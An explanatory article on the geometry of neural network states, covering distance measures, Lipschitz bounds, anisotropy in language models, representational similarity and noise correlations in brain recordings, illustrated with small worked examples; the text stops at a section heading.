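# Nearby States and Similar Behaviour: How Robust High-Dimensional Neural Representations Are to Input Noise

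## Network states as points in a high-dimensional space

A neural network is a collection of simple units, such as nerve cells in a brain or numerical variables in a computer program, whose activities depend on an input and on one another. The activity of all n units at one moment is a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with n axes. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both use this picture because distances and directions in the space give them a precise way to ask whether similar inputs get similar responses. *Input noise* means small changes to the input that should not change the correct response, such as grain in a photograph or a typing error in a question. A network is robust to input noise to the extent that its behaviour stays the same when the noise is present.

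Nearby points often lead to similar behaviour, but they need not. Intuitions from three-dimensional space are a poor guide to spaces with thousands of dimensions.

### A network of three units

A simple example network receives two numbers, the brightnesses x₁ and x₂ of a left and a right patch. Its first unit copies x₁ and its second copies x₂. Its third unit's activity is ten times the difference x₁ − x₂, or zero if that difference is negative (a cutoff common in artificial networks). When the brightnesses are 0.6 and 0.5, the activities are 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0. This list is the network's *state*, h = (0.6, 0.5, 1.0). The *state space* has one axis per unit, so here the state is a point in three-dimensional space.

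If the left patch dims by 0.01, the new state is (0.59, 0.5, 0.9). The usual measure of how far the state has moved is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each unit. Here it is about 0.1, ten times the change in the input, and nearly all of it comes from the third unit.

A *readout* turns the network's state into behaviour. It can be as simple as one weighted sum of the activities or as complex as all the later layers of a large network. In the toy network, the readout is a rule for pressing a lever, such as "press if h₁ + h₂ is above 1".

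### From three units to thousands

These definitions apply to any number of neurons. *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* (Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues, 2013) described the activity of n neurons as an n-dimensional coordinate of firing rates, and applied this to 627 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. In the task, one of three cues indicated which picture the monkey should wait for. After the cue disappeared, the mean activity of the whole sample returned to baseline, but the states that followed the three cues remained measurably apart, a difference that the mean alone would not have revealed.

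Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2018) later released a larger data set, *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex*, with simultaneous recordings of ten thousand neurons in mice that viewed 2,800 natural images. Each response is a point in a space with ten thousand axes. The point describes a short time window rather than a single moment. As *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* sets out, each entry of the vector is a spike count or a fluorescence signal within that window, so the state depends a little on the window's width. The state also leaves out every unrecorded neuron, so two recorded states can coincide while the animal's brain is in two different conditions.

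The point moves over time, and *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of such recordings, describes a task as a trajectory through state space. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), which uses the term "neural state space" for both brains and artificial networks, notes that showing the same stimulus repeatedly produces a cloud of points because neurons vary from trial to trial. A brain therefore adds its own noise to any noise in the input. An artificial network without deliberate randomness should give the same state for the same input every time, but at scale even this takes engineering. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) wrote special low-level software for its V4 language models to make results reproducible to the last bit.

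Those models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position from layer to layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention result) + (feed-forward result),

where attention brings in information from other positions and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains the name of this running vector, the *residual stream*, by the plus signs: each layer adds to its input and does not replace it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score per possible next token. For the final state, then, the readout is short. For a state in an early layer it includes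 dozens of further layers.

DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 61 layers, and each takes a vector of 7,168 numbers as input. The stream between the layers is four times as wide, so the state at one token position has 28,672 numbers. Most language model experiments use a stream without this widening, where the state has a few thousand numbers.

### Two maps, and two places to fail

A function f maps the input x to a network state, and a readout g maps that state to behaviour. The behaviour is g(f(x)), and a small change in x can disrupt it if either f or g amplifies the change.

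The toy network shows both cases. Dimming the left patch by 0.01, as before, moves the state by 0.1. If the lever rule is "press if h₃ is above 0.95", the choice flips because h₃ falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The flip happens because f made the input change ten times larger. Under the rule "press if h₁ + h₂ is above 1", the same movement does not change the choice, because the sum only drops from 1.10 to 1.09 and the rule gives h₃ no weight. Dimming both patches by 0.01 leaves h₃ unchanged and moves the state exactly as far as the input, about 0.014. But if the threshold for h₁ + h₂ is 1.095, the choice flips because the sum falls to 1.08. In this case f did not amplify the change, and the choice flipped because the state was close to a boundary in g.

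Any readout that ends in a choice has boundaries between states that lead to different choices, and at a boundary an arbitrarily small change in state can switch the choice. Researchers therefore often measure the scores that determine the choice, which vary smoothly, and treat the choice itself separately.

Whether a change counts as noise depends on the task. A dimmer left patch is noise if the task is to report that some light is on, but signal if the task is to compare the two patches. Context also affects the network's state. In the experiment by Stokes and colleagues, the neurons' response to a given picture began in a way specific to that picture, then moved to different final states depending on the cue the monkey had seen earlier. So x has to include everything that shapes the state, including the recent past, or f will look erratic even when it is working correctly.

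The same recordings give reason for caution about treating g as fixed. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the cue from activity recorded 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appeared. The classifier worked on activity from about 100 to 200 milliseconds but failed on later activity, although classifiers trained on that later activity could still identify the cue. The information had moved to other directions in state space, where a readout fixed on the original directions could not detect it.

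### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

Two quantities describe how strongly a map stretches small changes. The *Jacobian*, J, is the matrix of partial derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. For the toy network at x = (0.6, 0.5), its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −10). For small changes,

Δh ≈ J Δx,

that is, the output change is about the Jacobian times the input change. The stretch depends on direction. If both patches brighten together, the state moves as far as the input. If one brightens while the other dims by the same amount, the state moves about 14.2 times as far (the square root of 201), and no direction does worse.

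The Jacobian is accurate only near the input at which one computes it. At x = (0.5, 0.6), where the right patch is brighter, the third unit is silent and the third row of the Jacobian is (0, 0), which predicts that the unit won't respond to any change in the input. But brightening the left patch by 0.2 raises the unit's response from 0 to 1.0, because the input crosses the cutoff.

A guarantee that holds everywhere needs the *Lipschitz constant*, L, the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between any two points:

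‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

where the double bars stand for length. For the toy network L is 14.2, the worst stretch of the Jacobian anywhere. Some maps have no finite L. One is self-attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions; *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that its stretch grows without limit as the inputs get larger, so that every known bound assumes inputs of limited size.

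Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the maps in a chain gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole chain, but this bound can be very loose. The readout h₁ + h₂ has a constant of √2, about 1.4, and f has a constant of 14.2, so the bound is 20. The true constant is only 1.4, because f's largest stretch is almost entirely along the third unit, to which this readout gives no weight. The bound is tight only when the direction of each map's largest output change lines up with the direction the next map stretches most.

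This assumption becomes very unrealistic over many layers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with limits on every weight matrix so that they could calculate a bound for the whole network, since the exact constant is computationally hard to find. A model of 145 million parameters with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the network with this higher bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is therefore correct but almost useless for predicting how the network behaves on real text.

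Engineers can still use the idea for one part of a network. To make training stable, DeepSeek requires the matrix that carries V4's widened stream from one layer to the next to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to one. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix, or by a product of them, cannot lengthen it. This guarantee covers only what the stream carries over, not what each layer adds to it.

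### What thousands of dimensions change

Arguments about noise rely heavily on two facts about high-dimensional spaces. The first is that random directions are nearly perpendicular. If two arrows of length 1 point in independent random directions in n dimensions, we can turn the axes so that the first arrow lies along axis one. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is then the first coordinate of the second arrow. Because that arrow's direction is random, the squares of its n coordinates all have the same average. They add up to 1, so each is 1/n on average, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so the arrows are typically far from perpendicular. In 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01, and about two thirds of random pairs lie within 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

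Neuroscientists use similar words for a finding about how a brain arranges its signals. Bayones and colleagues call dimensions "near-orthogonal" when the directions for, say, a remembered stimulus and a planned movement are almost perpendicular in recorded activity, which keeps the two signals from interfering. How surprising this is depends on how many dimensions the activity uses, since recorded states often occupy only a small part of the space. In ten dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.32, so a measured value near zero would be more surprising than in ten thousand.

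Independent noise across many units moves the network's state much farther than it moves any single unit, but in no fixed direction. Suppose that 10,000 units each receive independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared length of the total displacement is the sum of 10,000 squares averaging 0.01 each, or about 100. The state therefore moves by about 10, and if the noise is normally distributed, the distance is almost always between 9.7 and 10.3.

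A readout along a fixed direction w of length 1, chosen without regard to the noise, changes by the sum of the 10,000 small changes, each weighted by the corresponding component of w. The variance of this sum is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 because w has length 1. The standard deviation is therefore 0.1, the same as for one unit. The noise moves the state by 10 but the readout by only about 0.1. This factor of 100 is √n again, because the noise points in a random direction and is therefore almost perpendicular to w.

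Suppose two states lie a distance of 1 apart along w, with a threshold halfway between them. Noise moves each state ten times that distance, but the readout still makes almost no mistakes, because an error requires a shift of 0.5 along w towards the threshold. A shift that large is five standard deviations of the noise in that direction and happens about once in 3.5 million trials.

All of this assumes that the noise is independent across units. If the noise is common to all the units, so that they rise and fall together by 0.1, the displacement still has a length of about 10, but it lies along a single direction, and a readout that averages the units shifts by the full 0.1. Making a readout's weights ten times larger increases both its noise and its signal tenfold, so the noise should be measured relative to the signal.

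### Random noise, chosen noise and a push on the state itself

A claim that a network is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of disturbance. Suppose a map with 10,000 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves all the others at their original length. Random input noise of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.01 along the stretched direction, so the output moves by about 1.4. A change of the same length made entirely along that direction moves the output by 100. An *adversarial perturbation*, a small input change chosen to alter the output as much as possible, can therefore expose a weakness that random testing would miss. Accuracy on clean data can miss it too. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy, about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with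 the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as adversarial perturbations grew.

Experimenters can also change the state directly, by adding a vector to h and applying the readout to the result. This tests g alone. It can also create states that no input would produce. The toy network has two inputs and three units, so its possible states form a bent two-dimensional sheet inside the three-dimensional space. Adding 0.1 to the third unit of (0.6, 0.5, 1.0) gives (0.6, 0.5, 1.1), which lies off the sheet, so no pair of brightnesses can produce it.

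Perturbing the state directly and perturbing the input can therefore give opposite results. Under the rule "press if h₃ is above 0.95", no push of length 0.04 on the state can flip the choice, but an input change of 0.01 does, because f turns that change into a movement of 0.1. The reverse happens with a readout that computes h₃ − 10(h₁ − h₂). This readout is exactly zero for every input in which the left patch is brighter, so input noise that leaves the left patch brighter has no effect on it, but a direct push of 0.1 on the first unit changes it by 1.

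## What the distance between two states measures

The toy network's states moved some Euclidean distance, and the choice either flipped or stayed the same. Researchers who study trained networks often find that two states are close and infer that the two inputs will lead to similar behaviour. Whether this inference is right depends on how they measure closeness and how the readout uses the state.

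### Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the pullback metric

The *Euclidean distance* between two states h and h′ is the length of their difference, ‖h − h′‖. It weights every unit equally and does not depend on the readout.

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖),

where the dot product h · h′ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling every activity in a state makes no difference to it. It does depend on where zero lies. Adding the same large vector to two states pushes their cosine towards 1, even though the difference between them is the same as before.

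The *pullback metric* measures a small displacement by its effect on the output. Let J be the Jacobian of the readout g at the state h. A small displacement δ changes the output by about Jδ, and the squared length of that change is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ,

where the superscript T means that rows and columns swap places. The matrix JᵀJ carries the output's measure of distance back to the state space, hence the name. It ignores every direction in which the output does not change. Because J belongs to a single point, it also ignores whatever happens farther away.

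A network with two units shows how much these measures can differ. Its readout has weights (1, 0), so the score is h₁, and the network assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The states (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) get different classes though they are only 0.2 apart, while (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 5) get the same class though they are 5 apart. Cosine similarity doesn't track class here either. It is 0.9992 for (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, 5), which get different classes, and 0.02 for (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 5), which get the same class.

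The pullback distance in this network is the difference in h₁, because J = (1, 0). It is 0.2 for both pairs whose states are in different classes and 0 for the pair whose states are in the same class. But the pullback distance does not determine whether two states share a class. The states (0.1, 0) and (10, 0) are 9.9 apart by the pullback metric, yet both belong to class A because the class depends only on the sign of the score.

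### The same behaviour with different distances

Multiplying the first unit's activity by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 leaves every input's score unchanged, but it moves the states (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. With a factor of 100 they are 20 apart, while the pair that shares a class is still 5 apart, so the order of the two distances has reversed without any change in behaviour. The cosine drops from 0.9992 to −0.6. Only the pullback distance is still 0.2, because the smaller weight cancels the larger displacement.

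In a layer whose units cut off negative values at zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, changes the distances between states but not the network's output. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out a general version for embeddings, which are learned vectors that represent things such as words or films. Their models predict a user's choices from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by some factor, and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by it, changes the cosines between items but not the predictions. In one extreme case, the factors can be chosen so that the cosine between any two different items is zero.

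Training leaves this freedom if it penalises large values in the product of the user and item matrices, but not if it penalises large values in each matrix separately. Separate penalties give a unique solution, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that solution gives the most meaningful similarities. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but have not proved it.

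Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective is at fault, not cosine similarity. If every item vector must have length 1 during training, rescaling the coordinates would break that rule. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling factors have already distorted their directions. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

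The reply is right when there are many items that point in varied directions, but the claim in its proof is too broad. Suppose there are two item vectors, (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both vectors at length 1 but raises their cosine to 0.5.

### A few dimensions can dominate

In many language models, the states of unrelated words point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. To find its source, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of two states h and h′ into a sum of one term per dimension, hᵢh′ᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖). They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four transformers with 768 dimensions each. In GPT-2's last layer, the mean cosine was 0.885, and three dimensions supplied 97% of it. In XLNet's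 last layer, one dimension had a mean activity of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

A large constant offset would raise all the cosines without necessarily changing which pairs of tokens are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the dominant dimensions and computed the cosines again. When they removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

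They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer.

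In newer models, the effect of removing outlier dimensions varies from model to model. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models and picked out the dimensions with extreme activity on at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand dimensions. Setting them to zero cut next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, but barely changed it in OPT-13B (42.7% to 42.5%) or Gemma-9B (48.4% to 48.0%). Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

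In most of these models, the outlier dimensions push the prediction towards frequent words such as "the". The two studies selected dimensions by different criteria, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But a dimension that dominates a distance may still affect behaviour, so standardising the dimensions to correct for this dominance can shrink one that the readout relies on.

Recent studies still find anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports mean cosines above 0.85 between random states in the middle layers of every model in five families. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares cosine similarity with measures that use only the rank order of the activities. The study removes the dominant dimensions in nineteen text encoders and traces the gap between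 the two kinds of measure to those dimensions.

The most extreme case is Mamba, a language model that compresses the text it has read into a running state. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), the final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over each sentence instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453. The final states did differ, typically in the third or fourth decimal place. As the two-unit network shows, a cosine near 1 does not determine whether a readout can use such small differences.

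### Distance measured by the next token

The pullback metric avoids these problems, but it requires choosing an output and a way to measure changes in it. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token. Changes in these probabilities are usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) motivates this choice by noting that states close in Euclidean distance may give very different token probabilities, while distant states may give similar ones, the same mismatch as in the two-unit network.

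Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derived the corresponding metric for a state in a middle layer. A small displacement δ changes the prediction by

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

J is the Jacobian from that layer to the final state, and H describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in the final state. If H is the identity matrix, G is again JᵀJ, apart from the choice of output.

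The effect of H is easiest to see with only two possible tokens, which have probabilities p and 1 − p. Changing the difference between their scores by a small amount s gives a divergence of about ½p(1 − p)s². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%, so the same change in scores produces about 25 times as much divergence when the tokens are equally likely.

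Wang and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by steering models, which means adding a vector to the state to change the output in a chosen way. For example, they made a model favour "runs" over "run" while disturbing its predictions for unrelated tokens as little as possible. They repeated the procedure with Euclidean distance in place of G. For the same change in the target, the Euclidean version disturbed the other predictions more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, the pullback metric did better in only 70% of cases. The tests covered three verb inflections, and the figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers and use an approximation of the metric.

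G also assigns zero distance to steps in some directions, but this holds only for small steps. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that a matrix of this form is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at zero displacement. The curvature of the intervening layers does not contribute there, because the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero. This is no longer true at a finite distance, so a long step in one of these directions can still change the output.

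### Training magnifies differences near decision boundaries

The same construction can measure small distances between inputs by the distances between the network states they produce. J is then the Jacobian of f, the map from input to state, and JᵀJ determines how far a small input change moves the state. The square root of the determinant of JᵀJ is the factor by which f scales a small area of input space.

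When the left patch is brighter, JᵀJ for the three-unit toy network has rows (101, −100) and (−100, 101). Its determinant is 201, so the network enlarges small areas by a factor of √201, or about 14.2. When the right patch is brighter, the third unit is silent and the factor is 1. The same difference between two inputs can therefore produce different distances between states, depending on which patch is brighter.

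Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, asked whether training makes the magnification factors large where the class changes. They measured distances between hidden states. With output probabilities, the answer would almost automatically be yes, because a classifier's probabilities have to change quickly near a boundary.

In the first experiment, small networks learned to separate points on either side of a wavy line. The magnification had no clear relation to the line before training, but was largest near it afterward. The next experiment used a network trained on handwritten digits and gradually blended an image of a 7 into an image of a 6. The magnification was small at both ends and rose in the middle, near the point where the network's classification changed. A 34-layer network for classifying photographs showed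 the same pattern between images of a horse and a frog, more strongly in its later layers. The magnification also rose near boundaries that the network had misplaced, but not between three correctly classified images of the same class.

This effect does not always require class labels. With Barlow Twins, a method that learns from unlabelled images, the researchers found magnification near the boundaries of a classifier that they trained afterwards. With SimCLR, another such method, they saw no clear pattern. They suggest that Euclidean distance may be the wrong measure for SimCLR's features, because the method normalises them.

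The evidence comes from toy tasks and from one- or two-dimensional slices through image space, where blends of two photographs are not natural images. Still, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, so the magnified regions may not be far from real data.

If the pattern is general, distances between hidden states partly reflect the classes that a network has learned, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary end up farther apart than two equally different inputs within a class. But this magnification also applies to input noise. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether the magnification improves generalisation, and note that a network could become too sensitive to small changes in its input.

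### Distances in noisy recordings

Even the Euclidean distance is hard to estimate from brain recordings. Suppose an experimenter records 800 neurons in two conditions, with 20 trials per condition, and every neuron's activity has a trial-to-trial variance of 20. The average over 20 trials then has an error variance of 1 per neuron, and the difference between two such averages has an error variance of 2. Over 800 neurons, these errors add 1,600 to the squared distance. The measured distance is therefore about 40 even if the two conditions have the same true state.

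On average, errors can only add to the squared distance, because squares are never negative. The variance of a neuron's activity often rises with its firing rate, so this bias can grow when neurons become more active. The true distance between two states can also grow with activity, since doubling all the firing rates doubles it.

Stokes and colleagues corrected for this with a null distribution. They shuffled the trial labels many times, computed the distance each time, and subtracted the median of these shuffled distances from the measured distance. After the correction, the states that followed the three cues began to differ about 50 milliseconds after the cue appeared and were farthest apart at about 230 milliseconds. The separation shrank after each further stimulus, and by the third delay in a trial it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.056).

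Subtracting a null value works well for detecting a difference but can greatly underestimate its size. If the true distance in the example is 10, the measured distance is about √(100 + 1,600), or 41.2, and subtracting the null value of 40 leaves only 1.2.

Cross-validation avoids this upward bias. The experimenter splits the trials into two halves, computes the difference between the conditions in each half, and takes the dot product of the two difference vectors. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average and leave the true squared distance, here 100. A single estimate can be negative because errors can lower the result as well as raise it.

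A correction should not remove the whole link between distance and activity, because part of it is real. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) trained an artificial recurrent network, in which every unit's activity is available, on a task with two context cues. The distance between the states for the two contexts rose with mean activity while the cue was on. During the low-activity delay that followed, the distance fell but stayed above zero, as in the monkeys. How much a given distance helps a readout also depends on the direction of the noise, which the next section covers.

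### Comparing whole sets of distances

The units of one network have no natural counterparts in another network or in a brain. *Representational similarity analysis* avoids matching units by computing the distance between the states for every pair of stimuli in each system, then correlating the two tables of distances. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a related method, subtracts the mean state in each system, compares the dot products between states, and gives a score from 0 to 1.

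Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that similarity scores such as linear CKA measure how closely linear readouts from two systems agree on average. Let X be the matrix of states in the first system, with one row per stimulus, and let z be a list of target values, one per stimulus. The best linear readout, with a penalty on large weights, produces the values K_X z, where K_X is proportional to XXᵀ. A second system with states Y produces K_Y z. The agreement between the two readouts is their dot product, zᵀK_XK_Yz. Its average over random targets that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 is the sum of the diagonal entries of K_XK_Y. Scaling this average to lie between 0 and 1 gives the linear CKA score.

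CKA is therefore an average over all possible targets, and the result for a particular task may be far from that average. In the two-unit network with four stimuli, the first unit takes the values ±0.1 and the second ±5, in all four combinations. Multiplying the first unit by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 gives a network with identical behaviour, but the CKA score between the two networks is only 0.24. Silencing the first unit instead gives a score of 1.00 to two decimal places, although the network can no longer tell the two classes apart. For a particular task, it is better to compare the readouts directly, as Harvey and colleagues suggest.

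They also studied the *Procrustes distance*, which is the distance left between two sets of states after rotating and reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible. With suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the average difference between the two systems' linear readouts is also small. The converse holds only if the difference between K_X and K_Y lies in few directions. When it is spread over many, the two sets of states can have clearly different shapes even though their readouts differ little on average.

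Anisotropy can distort these comparisons too. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares tables of cosine distances from twelve models. The table for the base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven, including 0.19 with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The paper attributes this to the states pointing in such similar directions that numerical noise dominates the cosines. This is plausible, but the low correlations could also reflect a real difference between the models.

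### When distance supports a conclusion about behaviour

Whether a small Euclidean distance guarantees the same choice depends on the readout's margin and Lipschitz constant. Suppose the choice depends on a score with Lipschitz constant L, and the score at a given state is a margin m away from the value at which the choice would switch. Then every state closer than m/L to that state leads to the same choice. For the state (0.1, 0) in the two-unit network, m is 0.1 and L is 1, so the safe distance is 0.1. After the tenfold rescaling, L is 0.1 and the safe distance is 1, so it grows by the same factor as the states and the conclusion doesn't change.

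The same bound also implies that two states whose scores differ by s must be at least s/L apart. Both conclusions require a deterministic readout and a state that includes everything the readout uses. A large distance alone does not show whether the scores differ, since the readout may ignore the direction in which the states differ. Newhouse and colleagues found that the known bound on L for transformers can be so large that the guaranteed safe distance is practically zero.

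Cosine similarity gives the same kind of bound only if the readout ignores the length of the state. One can then scale both states to length 1, which makes the distance between them √(2 − 2cos). The bound still requires the margin and the Lipschitz constant.

The pullback metric predicts how much the output changes for steps small enough that the Jacobian hardly varies along them. For a longer move, the total length of many small steps along a path gives an upper limit on the change in output, because the output may double back on the way.

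If two sets of states have the same pairwise Euclidean distances, one set is a shifted, rotated or reflected copy of the other. Every linear readout of the first set then has a counterpart for the second that gives exactly the same outputs on the stimuli compared. A centered kernel alignment (CKA) score that is close to 1, but not equal to it, only shows that readouts from the two sets agree well on average over random targets.

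## When noisy clouds of states can be told apart

Noise in the input or in the network's own units spreads the states for one input into a cloud around their mean. Two clouds can overlap when their means are far apart or stay separate when their means are close, so how often a readout confuses two inputs depends on the shape of the clouds as well as the distance between their means.

### Noise covariance and d-prime

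The *noise covariance* Σ is a matrix that describes the shape of a cloud. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance across repetitions. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of units i and j, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two inputs produce clouds with the same Σ, and let Δμ be the difference between their means. A linear readout with weights w puts the two means w · Δμ apart, while the noise makes its value fluctuate with a variance of wᵀΣw. The separation is largest, relative to the standard deviation of these fluctuations, when w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. That largest ratio is *d-prime*, and its square is

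(d′)² = ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ.

If the noise is normally distributed, a readout with its threshold halfway between the means is wrong on 31% of trials when d′ is 1, 16% when d′ is 2 and 7% when d′ is 3.

If two units each have a noise variance of 1 and the means of the two clouds differ by (1, 1), the Euclidean distance between the means is 1.41, whatever the correlation ρ between the units' noise. The formula gives (d′)² = 2/(1 + ρ), so d′ is about 1.05 when ρ is 0.8 and about 3.16 when ρ is −0.8. The best linear readout errs on 30% of trials in the first case and on 6% in the second.

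The signal here lies along the diagonal on which both units rise together, and the noise along this diagonal has a variance of 1 + ρ. When the correlation ρ is positive, noise tends to push both units in the same direction, as a real change in the input would. When it is negative, the errors largely cancel as the readout adds the two activities.

If the mean difference is (1, −1) instead, the two results swap, so neither sign of correlation is harmful in itself. The review *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) lists recordings from the retina and cortex in which the particular structure of the correlations helps.

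A unit whose mean response is the same for both states can still help tell them apart. With a mean difference of (1, 0), the first unit alone has a d′ of 1. If the second unit's noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, the readout h₁ − 0.8h₂ removes much of the shared noise and raises d′ to 1.67, a gain that measuring neurons one at a time would not reveal.

In n dimensions, the noise has n perpendicular principal directions with variances λ₁ to λₙ. If θᵢ is the angle between Δμ and the i-th of them, then

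(d′)² = ‖Δμ‖² (cos²θ₁/λ₁ + … + cos²θₙ/λₙ).

Strong noise does little harm if it is perpendicular to the signal. A direction with very weak noise can add a lot to d′ even when only a small part of the signal lies along it, which makes d′ hard to measure in large recordings.

### Noise that more units cannot remove

If each added unit brings a little signal and independent noise, (d′)² grows in proportion to n, and any two inputs would be distinguishable with a large enough population. To see when this fails, suppose the input varies only in a single number s, such as the tilt of a grating. Let v be the rate at which the mean state changes with s. The *linear Fisher information* is I = vᵀΣ⁻¹v, and a small change δs in s gives (d′)² = I δs².

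Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, argued that the information stops growing only if the noise has a component along v, the direction in which the signal moves the state. They called the correlations this noise produces *differential correlations*, because the covariance it adds between two units is proportional to the product of the derivatives of the units' means with respect to s.

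Input noise produces this pattern. In the three-unit network with two brightness patches, when the left patch is the brighter one, a flicker in it moves the state along (1, 0, 10), just as a real change in its brightness would. A thousand copies of the three units would all move together, so averaging them could not separate the flicker from a real change. The cortex may have a similar problem. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that cortical neurons receive their signals from a smaller population and must also inherit its noise.

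The size of the cap follows in a few steps. Write the covariance as

Σ = Σ₀ + ε vvᵀ,

where ε is the variance of the noise along the signal, in units of s squared, and Σ₀ is the rest. Let I₀ = vᵀΣ₀⁻¹v be the information without the extra noise. The best readout w has to satisfy Σw = v. Trying w = kΣ₀⁻¹v gives

Σw = k(v + ε v I₀) = k(1 + εI₀)v,

so k = 1/(1 + εI₀). The information is vᵀw, or

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

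Equivalently, 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε. However large I₀ becomes, I cannot exceed 1/ε.

Suppose each unit contributes 0.01 to I₀ and ε is also 0.01. With a thousand units, the information is 9.1, compared with 10 without the extra noise. With ten thousand it is 50 instead of 100, and with a million it is 99 instead of 10,000. If each unit has a private noise variance of 1, its mean response changes by 0.1 when s changes by 1, and the extra noise gives any two units a correlation of only about 0.0001. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expected such correlations to be very small and hidden by other, harmless ones, but found that their effect on a decoder is easier to detect.

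### Recordings from thousands of neurons

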